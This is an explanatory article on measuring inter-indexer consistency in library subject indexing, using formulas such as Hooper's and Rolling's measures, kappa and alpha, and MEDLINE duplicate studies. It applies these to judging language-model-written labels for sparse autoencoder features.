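# Inter-indexer consistency as a way to judge labels for learned model features

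## What are subject headings and feature labels, and why compare them?

Inter-indexer consistency is the degree to which two people, working independently, give the same document the same subject headings. Librarians and database producers have measured it since the 1950s. Researchers who study the insides of language models now break a model's internal activity into many thousands of components, called features, and have other language models write a short label for each one. Their problem is similar to the indexers' because nobody has a list of the correct labels. An obvious response is to have several models label the same feature and see whether they agree, and indexing researchers have studied for decades how well that kind of agreement indicates quality.

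### What an indexer does

A heading, or index term, is a word or phrase that an indexer assigns to a document to say what it is about. *Methods for examining documents, determining their subjects, and selecting indexing terms* (1985), a since-withdrawn ISO standard, divides indexing into three stages that overlap in practice. The indexer examines the document and establishes its subject content, identifies the principal concepts, and expresses them in the terms of the indexing language. The information scientist F. W. Lancaster divided the work into two steps, conceptual analysis (deciding what the document is about) and translation (expressing that in the system's vocabulary). The encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) repeats his division. Two indexers can disagree at either step.

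The vocabulary is usually controlled, meaning it is a fixed list of permitted headings. A large example is Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains for MEDLINE, its database of biomedical journal articles. Cultural Cartography's *english medical*, a dataset built from the 2026 edition, has 31,110 headings. Such a list is meant to spare searchers the many names that authors use for one concept, according to the library's *Principles of MEDLINE Subject Indexing*. The drawback is that indexers cannot use headings outside the list. The library's training page *Introduction to Indexing* contrasts myocardial infarction, which has its own heading, with Van der Woude syndrome, which had none at the time, so indexers had to use the closest headings available.

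Aronson, Mork and colleagues (2008), in *NLM Medical Text Indexer*, reproduce a MEDLINE record that shows the whole process. The article is about bupivacaine, a local anesthetic that can poison the heart if accidentally injected into the bloodstream. The experimenters measured how it blocks a calcium current in hamster heart cells. The National Library of Medicine's training page *The Indexing Process* describes how an indexer should read an article like this. The indexer should start with the title, read the introduction as far as the statement of purpose, and then scan the body, concentrating on methods and results. The indexer should choose subjects that the article discusses rather than merely mentions, and ignore suggested future applications and any conclusions the text doesn't support. The abstract should be read late, to check for anything missed.

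The next step, translation, produced nine headings in this case. The drug became *Bupivacaine* and also *Anesthetics, Local*, the class it belongs to. The abstract's "Ca channel" became *Calcium Channels* and the narrower *Calcium Channels, L-Type*. *Heart* covered the tissue, and *Dose-Response Relationship, Drug* covered the range of concentrations tested. The remaining three, *Animals*, *Cricetinae* (hamsters) and *Male*, are check tags. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) describes these as headings that indexers must include for every article, such as those for species, sex and age group. Some headings also have a subheading that narrows them, as in *Heart/drug effects*, and four have an asterisk, which marks what the article is mainly about, according to the library's page *Major Topics*.

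The indexer presumably took the heading *Male* from the body of the article, since neither the title nor the abstract mentions the animals' sex. The library's recommendation program, working from the title and abstract, missed *Male* but found the other eight headings, though it ranked one of them too low for the indexer to see. It also produced headings that the indexer had not used, and Aronson and colleagues judged five of these useful: *Calcium*, *Heart Ventricles*, *Calcium Channel Blockers*, *Membrane Potentials* and *Patch-Clamp Techniques* (the recording method). A second indexer who assigned these five along with the original nine would differ from the first on five of fourteen headings, and it would be hard to say that either had made a mistake.

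### What a feature label is

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite such a list as a few active features out of many thousands. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. If $x$ is the list of activations, the SAE computes

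$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

where $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are numbers learned in training and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry of $f$ is one feature, and its value is how strongly the feature responds. A second linear step rebuilds $x$ from $f$. Training balances the accuracy of that reconstruction against a pressure to keep most entries at zero, and typically fewer than 1 percent of the features are active on any given input.

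This procedure doesn't name the features or decide in advance what each should stand for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. A typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many for a person to read one at a time, so they automate the job. They run a large body of text through the model and collect each feature's activating examples, the passages on which it responds. A language model called the explainer receives some of these passages and writes a label, a short statement of what they have in common. A second language model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict where the feature will respond.

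One example from Kim and colleagues is a feature that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". An explainer might label it "misspelled words". The scorer would get that label and a new set of passages, only some of which activate the feature, and would try to pick those out. If its guesses are accurate, the label scores well.

These stages match the indexer's fairly closely. Reading the activating examples corresponds to examining the document, spotting the typos to conceptual analysis, and wording the label to translation, except that there is no list of terms to translate into. Even this easy feature leaves room for disagreement. Two of the three words have *i* and *e* the wrong way round, so an explainer that received mostly words like those could reasonably write "words with *i* and *e* swapped". Another might write "informal writing with spelling errors". These labels lead to different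 predictions about a carefully edited essay with "adress" in it, and three examples aren't enough to tell which is right.

### No answer key

ISO describes an ideal in which a document gets the same terms whoever indexes it, and concedes that practice often falls short. But there may not be one right set of terms. Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026), in *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, trained language models to reproduce the professional indexes to two works of Voltaire. Their best model scored 0.67 on a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, which they treat as a lower bound because many headings counted as errors were sensible descriptions of the page. Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, questions the assumption that an objectively best indexing exists, since an indexer may choose what matters according to a point of view and the purposes of a particular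 service. However, Hjørland also reports that Elaine Svenonius and Dorothy McGarry examined 100 books and found that catalogers could assign headings objectively.

Both positions are partly right. Some headings are wrong. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, report that the library's current indexing program assigned *Malus*, the heading for apples, to 135 of 1,705 records where "apple" was a figure of speech or part of a name. For the hamster article, *Bupivacaine* is plainly right and *Malus* would be plainly wrong, but nobody can look up whether *Membrane Potentials* belongs on the list.

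Feature labels are harder to check than subject headings. An indexer could ask an article's author what it is about, or check the headings against keywords the author may have supplied, but a feature has no author to consult. Kim and colleagues note that features have no ground-truth explanation, that different explainers often write contradictory labels for the same feature, and that the methods for scoring labels can also disagree.

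Agreement is an appealing measure here because it requires only doing the job twice, with no answer key. Whether it can stand in for correctness depends on the difference between reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result, and validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. For example, if two clocks are set from an oven display that is ten minutes slow, their readings are reliable because they agree, but not valid because both are ten minutes slow.

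If the clocks had disagreed, at least one would have been wrong, which is why people often try to establish reliability before validity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the scores that feature labels receive. It tests only whether the scores are consistent, leaves open whether they capture interpretability, and calls consistency a precondition for any claim that they do. The reasoning holds for clocks but not for headings, because the two imagined indexers of the hamster article disagreed about five headings and were both right. Low agreement between two labels could likewise mean that one is wrong, or that both explainers found the same pattern and described it in different words or at different levels of generality.

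### How far the comparison goes

No published study appears to have applied inter-indexer consistency to feature labels, so the comparison is an analogy. The closest work borrows from qualitative research, where several coders independently interpret the same material and researchers take consensus among them as a sign of reliability. Kim and colleagues apply this idea by treating each explainer as a coder. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated interpretations of 40 features. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, a coder-agreement statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.83 on whether an interpretation was plausible enough to pass and 0.58 on a three-way classification. But they were judging finished interpretations, so their agreement doesn't show that two people labelling the features separately would arrive at the same labels.

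The word "consistency" can mislead people searching this literature. *Position* (2025) uses "feature consistency" to mean that separate training runs of an SAE converge on equivalent features, which is a property of the features, not their labels.

The analogy also depends on how alike the two jobs are, and they differ in how much material is available. An indexer has the whole document. ISO's standard warns against treating the abstract as a substitute for the text, and *Male* in the hamster record shows why. An explainer gets only a sample of what the feature does. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the median label score on one test rose from 0.73 when the explainer received 10 activating examples to 0.76 with 40, and was 0.75 with 60. Adding more examples soon stops helping, although even forty passages are a small fraction of the text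 that a model processes. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that a feature's score could change a good deal with the random draw of examples. Two explainers that receive the same forty passages may therefore agree because of which passages happened to be drawn.

Since April 2022, the National Library of Medicine has automatically indexed all its MEDLINE journals from titles and abstracts, with people reviewing selected records. Giustini and colleagues conclude that about a third of records still need human correction. The older consistency studies date from when human indexers read the articles.

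A published article is also reliably about something, while a feature may not be. Kim and colleagues have a category for features that respond to passages with no coherent pattern. An explainer can still write a fluent label for such a feature, and a second explainer might write a similar one. Kim and colleagues warn that agreement among explainers may reflect shared biases, in which case the explainers could agree on a wrong label. Human indexers also share habits, since they learn from the same manuals.

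Feature labels are easier to test directly than subject headings. A label is in effect a prediction of where the feature will respond, so a scorer can test each label directly, even if the scorer is another fallible language model. ISO's nearest equivalent is to test indexing by its retrieval results, measuring how many of the relevant documents a search finds and how many of the documents it finds are relevant. This measures how well the headings serve searchers, and the results depend on what they search for.

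Finally, subject headings and feature labels differ in form. MEDLINE indexers generally give an article 5 to 15 headings, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Indexing with MeSH Vocabulary*, and ISO advises against any arbitrary limit. Exhaustivity, the number of a document's topics that get a heading, varies between indexers. Two indexers can therefore agree in part, and because both choose from the same list, anyone can count the headings they share without interpreting them. An explainer usually writes one sentence of free text, so comparing two labels requires interpretation. For example, "misspelled words" and "typos" have no word in common but mean the same thing, while "words with *i* and *e* swapped" shares a word with "misspelled words" but means something narrower.

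## How is agreement between two indexers calculated?

Two indexers who share six headings may agree almost completely or hardly at all, depending on how many headings they used altogether. Researchers therefore divide the number of shared headings by some total. They mostly use one of two formulas, which give quite different numbers for the same pair of indexers.

### Hooper's measure and Rolling's measure

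Suppose one indexer gives an article 10 headings, another gives it 8, and 6 of the headings are the same. Hooper's measure divides the shared headings by all the distinct headings that the two indexers used:

$$H = \frac{A}{A+M+N} = \frac{6}{6+4+2} = 0.50$$

Here $A$ is the number of headings both indexers used, $M$ is the number only the first used, and $N$ is the number only the second used. Iivonen's Finnish review of consistency formulas, *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa* (1993), traces the method to Dorothy Rodgers, who described it in 1961, and Robert Hooper, who built on it in 1965. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva say in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency* (2011) that it is the most common choice for comparing pairs of indexers.

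Rolling's measure, from 1981, divides twice the shared headings by the sum of the two indexers' totals, $B$ and $C$:

$$R = \frac{2A}{B+C} = \frac{2 \times 6}{10+8} = 0.67$$

Rolling's formula doubles the number of shared headings because each one appears in both indexers' totals. Both measures are 0 when the indexers share no headings and 1 when their headings are identical, but in between, Rolling's is higher. A figure such as "67 percent consistency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

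Other fields use the same two formulas under different names. Hooper's measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Rolling's measure is the Dice coefficient, which equals the F1 score that machine-learning researchers use to compare a program's output with an answer key.

To see why, treat the indexer with 10 headings as the key. Of the other indexer's 8 headings, 6 are in the key, so precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Of the key's 10 headings, the other indexer found 6, so recall is 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

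$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} = 0.67$$

Switching which indexer serves as the key swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. F1 therefore measures only agreement, though it can look like a measure of correctness. Mork and colleagues report that the National Library of Medicine's recommendation program had an F1 of 0.58 in 2014, with the human indexers' headings as the key. That figure is also the Rolling score between the program and the indexers.

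### Why averages don't convert

For a single document, either measure can be calculated from the other. The number of distinct headings is $B+C-A$, so $H = A/(B+C-A)$ and $1+H = (B+C)/(B+C-A)$. Dividing $2H$ by $1+H$ cancels the shared denominator and leaves Rolling's measure:

$$R = \frac{2H}{1+H}$$

With $H = 0.50$ this gives 1/1.5, or 0.67, as before. $R$ increases with $H$, so the two measures always rank single documents in the same order.

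Converting an $H$ averaged over many documents to $R$ gives a figure that is too high unless every document has the same score. Suppose two indexers agree completely on one article and share no terms on another. Both measures are 1 for the first article and 0 for the second, so both average 0.50. But putting the average $H$ of 0.50 into the formula gives an $R$ of 0.67. This happens because the formula raises middling scores and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the average $R$ depends on how the individual scores are spread out.

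Converting an average score from Hooper's measure to Rolling's can produce a large error. Leininger (2000), in *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, used both measures on 60 records that a psychology database had accidentally processed twice. For indexing overall, the Hooper average was 49.02 percent, which converts to 65.8 percent, while the actual Rolling average was 63.32 percent. For classification codes, the Hooper average was 44.17 percent, which converts to 61.3 percent, while the actual Rolling average was 45.00 percent.

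The two code averages probably differ so little because most records had a single code, which meant the indexers either matched completely or not at all. The averages would be exactly these if 25 records matched completely, three had one code in common out of two, and the other 32 had none in common.

When scores are averaged, Hooper's and Rolling's measures can rank the same two kinds of consistency in opposite orders. In Leininger's data, overall consistency was slightly lower than what the study calls major-to-all term consistency by Hooper's measure (49.02 against 49.31 percent), but higher by Rolling's (63.32 against 62.59 percent).

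The conversion does work if researchers add up the counts from all the documents before calculating a single score. Mork and colleagues report a Hooper score of 40.85 percent for the library's program over 673,125 articles. That converts to 0.580, very close to their reported F1 of 0.581, as one would expect if they had pooled the counts. A drawback of pooling is that articles with many headings influence the result more than articles with few. To compare an older study that used Hooper's measure with a newer one that used Rolling's, researchers need the counts for each document.

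### The ceiling set by exhaustivity

Now suppose one indexer gives an article 10 headings and the other gives it 5, all of which are among the 10. The second indexer used nothing that the first didn't, but

$$H = \frac{5}{5+5+0} = 0.50$$

and no choice of headings could have made it higher. The most that $H$ can be is the smaller total divided by the larger. Rolling's measure has a ceiling too, which is 0.67 in this case.

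The two imagined indexers of the hamster article, with nine headings and fourteen, ran into this ceiling, and their $H$ was 9/14, or 0.64.

An $H$ of 0.50 can therefore describe different situations. The indexers with 10 and 8 headings each chose some that the other didn't, while those with 10 and 5 differed only in how far down the list of topics they went. Dividing the number of shared headings by each indexer's own total, an asymmetric measure that Iivonen also describes, can distinguish these cases. The indexers with 10 and 8 headings get 0.60 and 0.75, while those with 10 and 5 get 0.50 and 1.00. The score of 1.00 shows that the longer list contains every heading in the shorter one.

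### Several indexers, and headings that nearly match

Iivonen works through an example with four indexers and a book about labor relations at a Finnish company's mills. In translation, their headings were:

| Indexer | Headings |
|---|---|
| 1 | strikes; Finland; wood-processing industry |
| 2 | Finland; industrial action; paper industry; strikes; workplace democracy |
| 3 | industrial action; paper industry; workplace democracy |
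| 4 | labor disputes; trade union movement |

The usual method is to average $H$ over all pairs. Indexers 1 and 2 share two of six distinct headings (33.3 percent), indexers 2 and 3 share three of five (60 percent), and the other four pairs share none. The average is 15.6 percent. Without indexer 4 it would be 31.1 percent, because indexer 4 shares no headings with the others, which makes three of the six values zero.

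Rolling also proposed a version for groups, which multiplies the number of headings that everyone used by the number of indexers, then divides by the sum of each indexer's total number of headings. The result is zero in this example, which is a common problem with larger groups. In an earlier study by Iivonen, ten indexers used 167 different terms for ten books, but all ten indexers had only three of those terms in common. Rolling's weighted version partly counts headings that only some of the group used, and gives 19.2 percent here.

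In all these figures, *strikes*, *industrial action* and *labor disputes* count as completely different terms. Iivonen defends this strict matching by arguing that a one-character difference can matter to a search system. But the four indexers clearly had much the same subject in mind. When Iivonen treats those three terms as one concept, and the wood-processing and paper industries as another, the average $H$ rises from 15.6 to 45 percent.

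Other researchers give partial credit. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva count a pair such as *biomedical journals* and *scientific journals* as half a match. In their example, the indexers use three and four terms, with one exact match and one half match. The score is 1.5/(3 + 4 − 1.5), or 0.27, compared with 1/6, or 0.17, under exact matching. Allowing partial credit can affect the score more than choosing between Hooper's and Rolling's formulas. *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library* (Tonta, 1991) reports 16 percent consistency for exact matches and 36 percent for partial matches on the same 82 books.

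### Giving important headings more weight

Both formulas also count every heading equally, so agreeing that an article involves male animals counts as much as agreeing on the drug it is about. In *Indexing consistency and quality*, Zunde and Dexter (1969) proposed a measure that gives more weight to agreement on important headings. It uses fuzzy sets, in which a heading can belong to any degree from 0 to 1 instead of being simply in or out. A central heading might belong fully and a marginal one only slightly.

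A simplified version, which is an illustration rather than Zunde and Dexter's own formula, shows the effect. Replace each count in Hooper's measure with a sum of weights, so that the score is the total weight of the shared headings divided by the total weight of all the headings used. For the hamster article, let *Bupivacaine* have a weight of 1.0, *Calcium Channels* 0.8, and *Male* and *Cricetinae* 0.2 each. Now compare two pairs of indexers:

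| Pair | Shared headings | Headings only one indexer used | $H$ | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *Bupivacaine*, *Calcium Channels* | *Male*, *Cricetinae* | 0.50 | 1.8/2.2 = 0.82 |
| Second | *Male*, *Cricetinae* | *Bupivacaine*, *Calcium Channels* | 0.50 | 0.4/2.2 = 0.18 |

The weighted scores seem much more sensible, since the second pair disagreed about what the article was about. But somebody has to decide the weights, and there is no set of correct answers for importance either. A cruder option is to calculate consistency separately for the major headings, as Leininger did. That relies on the indexers' own judgments about which headings are major, and they can disagree about those too.

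### Agreement by chance

Two indexers who never read an article would still agree on some headings by chance if they assigned each heading about as often as indexers normally do. For most headings, chance adds very little agreement. The 2015 edition of MeSH had 27,455 headings, according to Mork and colleagues, and *Ranking the whole MEDLINE database according to a large training set* gives an average of about 10 per article, based on data from 2003. If indexers used all the headings equally often, one indexer would have a 10/27,455 chance, or about 1 in 2,700, of assigning a particular heading to a random article. The chance of both doing so independently would be about 1 in 7.5 million. Across all the headings, that adds up to about 0.004 shared headings per article.

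*A probabilistic automated tagger to identify human-related publications* reports that more than 60 percent of the articles in PubMed, the search service that includes MEDLINE, have the heading *Humans*. If two indexers each assigned it to 60 percent of articles at random, both would use it 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would omit it 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). They would therefore agree about *Humans* on 52 percent of articles by chance alone.

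Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the general form:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two indexers agreed about *Humans* on 90 percent of articles, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.79. Cohen's version estimates chance from each person's own habits. Fleiss's kappa pools everyone's choices, so the two aren't interchangeable.

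Raw agreement can mislead, as Artstein shows with a task in which people look for passages about the renaming of genes. Only about 200 of the text's more than 19,000 words and symbols belong to such passages. If two people each marked 200 with no overlap, they would still agree on about 98 percent of the text, because both left most of it unmarked. Kappa would be slightly below zero.

Kappa works well when each person puts every item into one of a few categories. It works poorly for subject headings, because indexers choose as many headings as they like from a very long list. Calculating kappa for one article requires treating every heading in the vocabulary as a yes-or-no decision and counting as an agreement each heading that neither indexer used.

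For the indexers with 10 and 8 headings and 6 in common, kappa depends on how many headings the vocabulary contains. With only 20 headings, kappa would be 0.40. With all 27,455, it would be 0.6666, almost exactly Rolling's 0.6667. In *F-measure*, Evans (2025) shows the same pattern with other numbers. Kappa rises from 0.675 with 192 joint absences towards the F1 score of 0.849 as the number of joint absences approaches 40,000. If indexers make up their own keywords, there is no fixed vocabulary, so the number of joint absences is unknown and kappa can't be calculated this way.

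With a long list, then, the correction changes almost nothing, even though chance agreement still matters. This version of kappa uses the same rate for every heading, so it treats matches on *Humans* and *Bupivacaine* as equally unlikely. Calculating a separate kappa for *Humans* across many articles avoids that mistake, but kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, experts checking health websites agreed 79.63 percent of the time on one criterion, yet Fleiss's kappa was −0.113 because one answer was much more common than the other. The same could happen with *Humans* in a journal of clinical medicine, where almost every article has that heading.

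Some researchers skip the correction for chance when people choose a single category from a long list. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* used the observed agreement as its kappa value because, with so many categories, the expected agreement would be close to zero. This is reasonable as long as no category is as common as *Humans*.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Artstein gives it as

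$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. For indexing, one could treat an article's whole set of headings as a single answer and use $1-H$ as the distance. $D_o$ would then be the average distance between two indexers' sets for the same article. $D_e$ would be the average distance between any two sets in the collection, whichever articles they came from.

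Suppose $D_o$ is 0.50 and $D_e$ is 0.80, which is below 1 because even unrelated articles often share *Humans*, *Male* and *Female*. Alpha is then 1 − 0.50/0.80, or 0.375, compared with an average $H$ of 0.50. If unrelated articles shared no headings, $D_e$ would be 1 and alpha would equal the average $H$. This version of alpha therefore takes account of common headings without requiring a count of the headings that neither indexer used.

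Alpha still depends on what is in the collection. Artstein imagines two people estimating the weights of elephants and mice. They might agree only at chance level about which elephants are heavier and which mice are heavier, but their agreement over all the animals would be almost perfect because both know that elephants are heavier than mice. Similarly, two indexers could get a high alpha on a collection that mixed surgery with botany, even if they agreed on little beyond which articles were about surgery. Calculating alpha separately for each field would show how little they agreed within each one.

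### Agreement with one's own earlier work

The same formulas apply when both sets of headings come from one person at different times, which is called intra-indexer consistency. Hurwitz (1969), in *A study of indexer consistency*, examined both kinds of consistency by comparing the terms that two indexers gave the same documents and by having indexers redo chapters of books they had indexed four to six months earlier.

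The sessions have to be far enough apart for the indexer to forget the first one. Iivonen rules out repeating the task on the same day and cites studies that waited one or two months. In Iivonen's example, an indexer first describes the labor relations book with *industrial action*, *Finland* and *paper industry*, and later with *strikes* and *Finland*. One of the four distinct headings appears in both sessions, so $H$ is 0.25. Rolling's measure is 2/5, or 0.40. Iivonen's table lists it as 20 percent because the calculation omits the factor of 2 in the numerator.

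Iivonen found that indexers agreed more with their own earlier work than with one another. Someone who always chooses *strikes* where colleagues choose *industrial action* will be consistent over time but never match them on that subject. High self-agreement shows that an indexer's habits are stable, but other indexers may not share them. Running one explainer twice on the same feature also tests self-agreement. The second run has no access to the first label, so there is no need to wait a month between runs, as there might be with a human indexer, but both labels still reflect the same model's tendencies.

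## How often do professional indexers choose the same headings?

Two professional indexers who work for the same database and follow the same rules typically agree on about half of the headings they use between them. When two organizations index the same articles, the share can be much smaller. In both cases, the share depends on which headings researchers count and what they accept as a match, so studies are hard to compare.

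### Articles that MEDLINE indexed twice

Some of the best evidence comes from mistakes. Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, found 760 articles, from 42 journal issues, that the National Library of Medicine had indexed twice. They compared the two sets of headings with Hooper's measure, and Mork and colleagues list the results by type of heading:

| Headings counted | Hooper's measure |
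|---|---|
| Check tags | 74.7% |
| Geographic headings | 56.6% |
| Main headings | 48.2% |
| All of these together | 55.4% |

"Main headings" here means headings, such as *Lung*, that are neither check tags nor place names. At 48.2 percent consistency, two indexers who each gave an article ten main headings would share six or seven.

The accidental duplicates in MEDLINE made a good natural experiment because the indexers did not know that anyone would compare their work. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva warn of the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently when they know that someone is studying them. Any study that recruits indexers for a test runs this risk. Researchers can also avoid it by looking up the same document in two databases, but then, unlike with the MEDLINE duplicates, the indexers may have followed different policies.

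The 42 issues were not chosen at random, and articles in the same issue often have similar subjects, so these 760 articles are less informative than 760 drawn from the whole database would be. The records had presumably also been through the library's quality control, which Funk and Reid call exemplary. If so, the figures describe finished records, and the indexers may have agreed less in their first drafts.

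In two earlier studies, the indexers knew about the test. F. W. Lancaster's 1968 study covered 16 articles and found 46.1 percent consistency, counting all headings. Lawrence Leonard's 1975 study covered 100 articles and found 48.2 percent by the same measure, compared with Funk and Reid's 55.4 percent. If being watched made the indexers more careful, it doesn't seem to have made them agree more, though Lancaster's sample was tiny and the studies are years apart. Funk and Reid also report a figure of 48.2 percent, but theirs leaves out check tags and place names.

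Later researchers have sometimes overlooked this work. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* says that nobody seems to have published on agreement among the library's indexers.

Accidental duplicates in the psychology database PsycINFO gave a similar result. Leininger's 60 duplicated records had an overall Hooper average of 49.02 percent, somewhat lower than Funk and Reid's 55.4 percent by the same measure. The PsycINFO records' Rolling average was 63.32 percent, and comparing that with Funk and Reid's Hooper figure would wrongly suggest that the psychology indexers agreed more.

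### What the MEDLINE indexers agreed about

Check tags probably have the highest consistency because indexers must consider them for every article. The list is also short, and whether the animals in a study were male is a question of fact. Some of the agreement is also due to chance, since so many articles are about humans. Even so, about a quarter of the check tags in a typical pair of records appeared in only one of them. An indexer can easily miss a sentence about the animals' sex, or decide that a few elderly patients don't justify the tag *Aged*.

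The figure for geographic headings is more surprising. Indexers seldom disagree about which country an article mentions, so they probably differed mostly over whether the country was important enough for a heading.

Funk and Reid found that indexers applied both headings and subheadings more consistently to an article's central concepts than to its peripheral points. This makes sense because two people who read an article about bupivacaine and the heart will both notice those topics, but each must decide whether to include lesser details, such as the recording method.

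Subheadings lowered agreement, because a combination such as *Heart/drug effects* matches only if both indexers choose the same heading and attach the same subheading to it. Funk and Reid therefore also compared "floating" subheadings, ignoring the headings they were attached to. If one indexer wrote *Heart/drug effects* and the other wrote *Calcium Channels/drug effects*, they would agree on the floating subheading but not on the combination. Indexers were more consistent on floating subheadings than on attached ones, so they sometimes chose the same aspect of a subject but attached it to different headings.

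Consistency also varied with the kind of subject. Headings from the MeSH categories for anatomy, organisms, and chemicals and drugs appeared more often than expected in the articles with high consistency. Headings for techniques and equipment, psychology and psychiatry, scientific disciplines, and health care appeared more often than expected in the articles with low consistency. Authors usually call a hamster or a drug by a name that is also in MeSH, but an article about how a hospital organizes its care might reasonably go under several headings, none of which the author used.

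The journal's indexing priority and the article's language and length made no difference to consistency. The result for length is a little odd, since a review by Iivonen includes short documents among the factors that earlier studies had linked to consistency. Perhaps articles in medical journals don't vary enough in length to show an effect.

### Two organizations, one thesaurus

In *Indexing Consistency*, Reich and Biever (1991) compared how two organizations indexed the same 236 articles from 1986. The US National Agricultural Library produces the AGRICOLA database, and the Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux in Britain produced the CAB database. From 1985, both took their terms from the CAB Thesaurus, a list of 48,000 cross-referenced terms. Reich and Biever corrected spelling errors, converted British spellings to American ones, and removed CAB's place names because the American library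 put those in a different field.

Consistency was 24 percent for the 185 articles from *Agronomy Journal* and 45 percent for the 51 from the *Journal of Animal Physiology and Animal Nutrition*. Reich and Biever's formula is the same as Rolling's, which gives higher percentages than Hooper's measure, the one Funk and Reid used. For the agronomy articles, the two organizations averaged 8.8 and 9.8 terms per article and shared 2.2, so consistency by Hooper's measure is 2.2/(8.8 + 9.8 − 2.2), or about 13 percent. The animal nutrition figure becomes about 29 percent, still far below the 48.2 percent for MEDLINE's main headings.

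The indexers disagreed partly because the thesaurus contained many terms with nearly the same meaning. For the same documents, one organization used *planting date* and the other *sowing date*, or one used *crop density* and the other *plant density*. Terms related to cold were a particular problem. CAB used *winter hardiness* where the American library used *cold stress*, and *cold resistance* where the American library used *winter hardiness*. Both organizations evidently recognized the subject, and a controlled vocabulary should have given them one name for it.

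In other cases they worked at different levels of detail. CAB gave one document the term *rumen gases*, while the American library listed the three gases separately and left out the collective term. For another document, CAB listed five species of grass, while the American library used the name of the botanical family. Each pair of records describes the same content, but under strict matching, *rumen gases* and the names of the three gases count as entirely different terms.

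The organizations also had different policies. The American library required scientific names for crops before harvest and common names afterwards, contrary to the thesaurus's instructions. CAB's indexers first chose terms for its printed indexes, then sometimes added others for online searching. At the time, CAB had 13 indexing units in different places, and as many as three of them had indexed some of the documents. The study is therefore perhaps a better guide to what searchers experience when they move between databases than to whether two people with the same thesaurus agree, which it does not test cleanly.

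### How much depends on what counts as a match

Reported consistency varies widely between studies. Iivonen puts the averages of the 34 studies reviewed in Leonard's *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (1977) at between 12.6 and 65 percent. In Karen Markey's 1984 review of 25 studies, the averages ran from 4 to 82 percent. Most averages were around 30 to 40 percent, according to Iivonen, who adds that most of the studies were student theses and that their different methods of calculation rule out direct comparison. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, whose survey includes later work, give a range of roughly 10 to 60 percent.

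Reich and Biever attribute at least part of Leonard's range to the rules for counting matches. Some researchers counted a match when indexers agreed on a concept, while others required them to use the same term. Under the lenient rule, *planting date* and *sowing date* would have counted as a match in Reich and Biever's own data.

Iivonen (1990), in *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, tested how much the rule for calculating consistency matters by comparing indexers from different organizations. Consistency was low overall, but it differed clearly depending on whether it was calculated from terms, concepts or aspects. In an earlier study, Iivonen had found considerably higher agreement on concepts than on terms. In Lancaster's two-step account of indexing, much of the disagreement therefore arises in translation, after the indexers have decided what the document is about.

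Iivonen's review describes how to move from comparing terms to comparing aspects by gradually relaxing the rule for when two terms match. At first, two terms count as one concept if they are synonyms, near-synonyms, or the singular and plural of one word. Next, a broader term and a narrower one can count as the same, as with *industrial action* and *strikes*. Finally, the researcher can accept terms with a familiar association, such as an activity and the person who does it, or a raw material and its product. Iivonen suggests that "aspect consistency" is a better name for the result at this last stage.

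A worked example shows the effect of the first two stages. Four people search for literature on European integration and can use either of two Finnish words for "integration", *integraatio* and *yhdentyminen*. Their average on the asymmetric measure (shared terms divided by each searcher's own total) is 58.3 percent with strict matching, 75.7 percent if the two words count as one concept, and 83.4 percent if broader and narrower terms also count as one.

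Relaxing the rule can go too far. Iivonen describes a study by Sievert and Verbeck that treated *medical education* and *medical services* as one concept, on the grounds that they probably referred to the same thing in journals about online searching. Part of their rule was to combine terms that referred to the same population. Iivonen objects that in a women's studies database this would make *women managers* and *women drivers* the same concept. Indexers would seem to agree often, but someone looking for articles about managers would be annoyed to get articles about drivers.

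### Does assigning more headings lower consistency?

Consistency usually seems to fall as indexers assign more terms to each article. Sievert and Andrews (1991), in *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts*, found signs of this in 71 articles that the database had indexed twice. Reich and Biever's two journals fit the same pattern. The agronomy articles received about 60 percent more terms than the animal nutrition articles, yet the two organizations shared slightly fewer of them, 2.2 compared with 2.6. However, the journals covered different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

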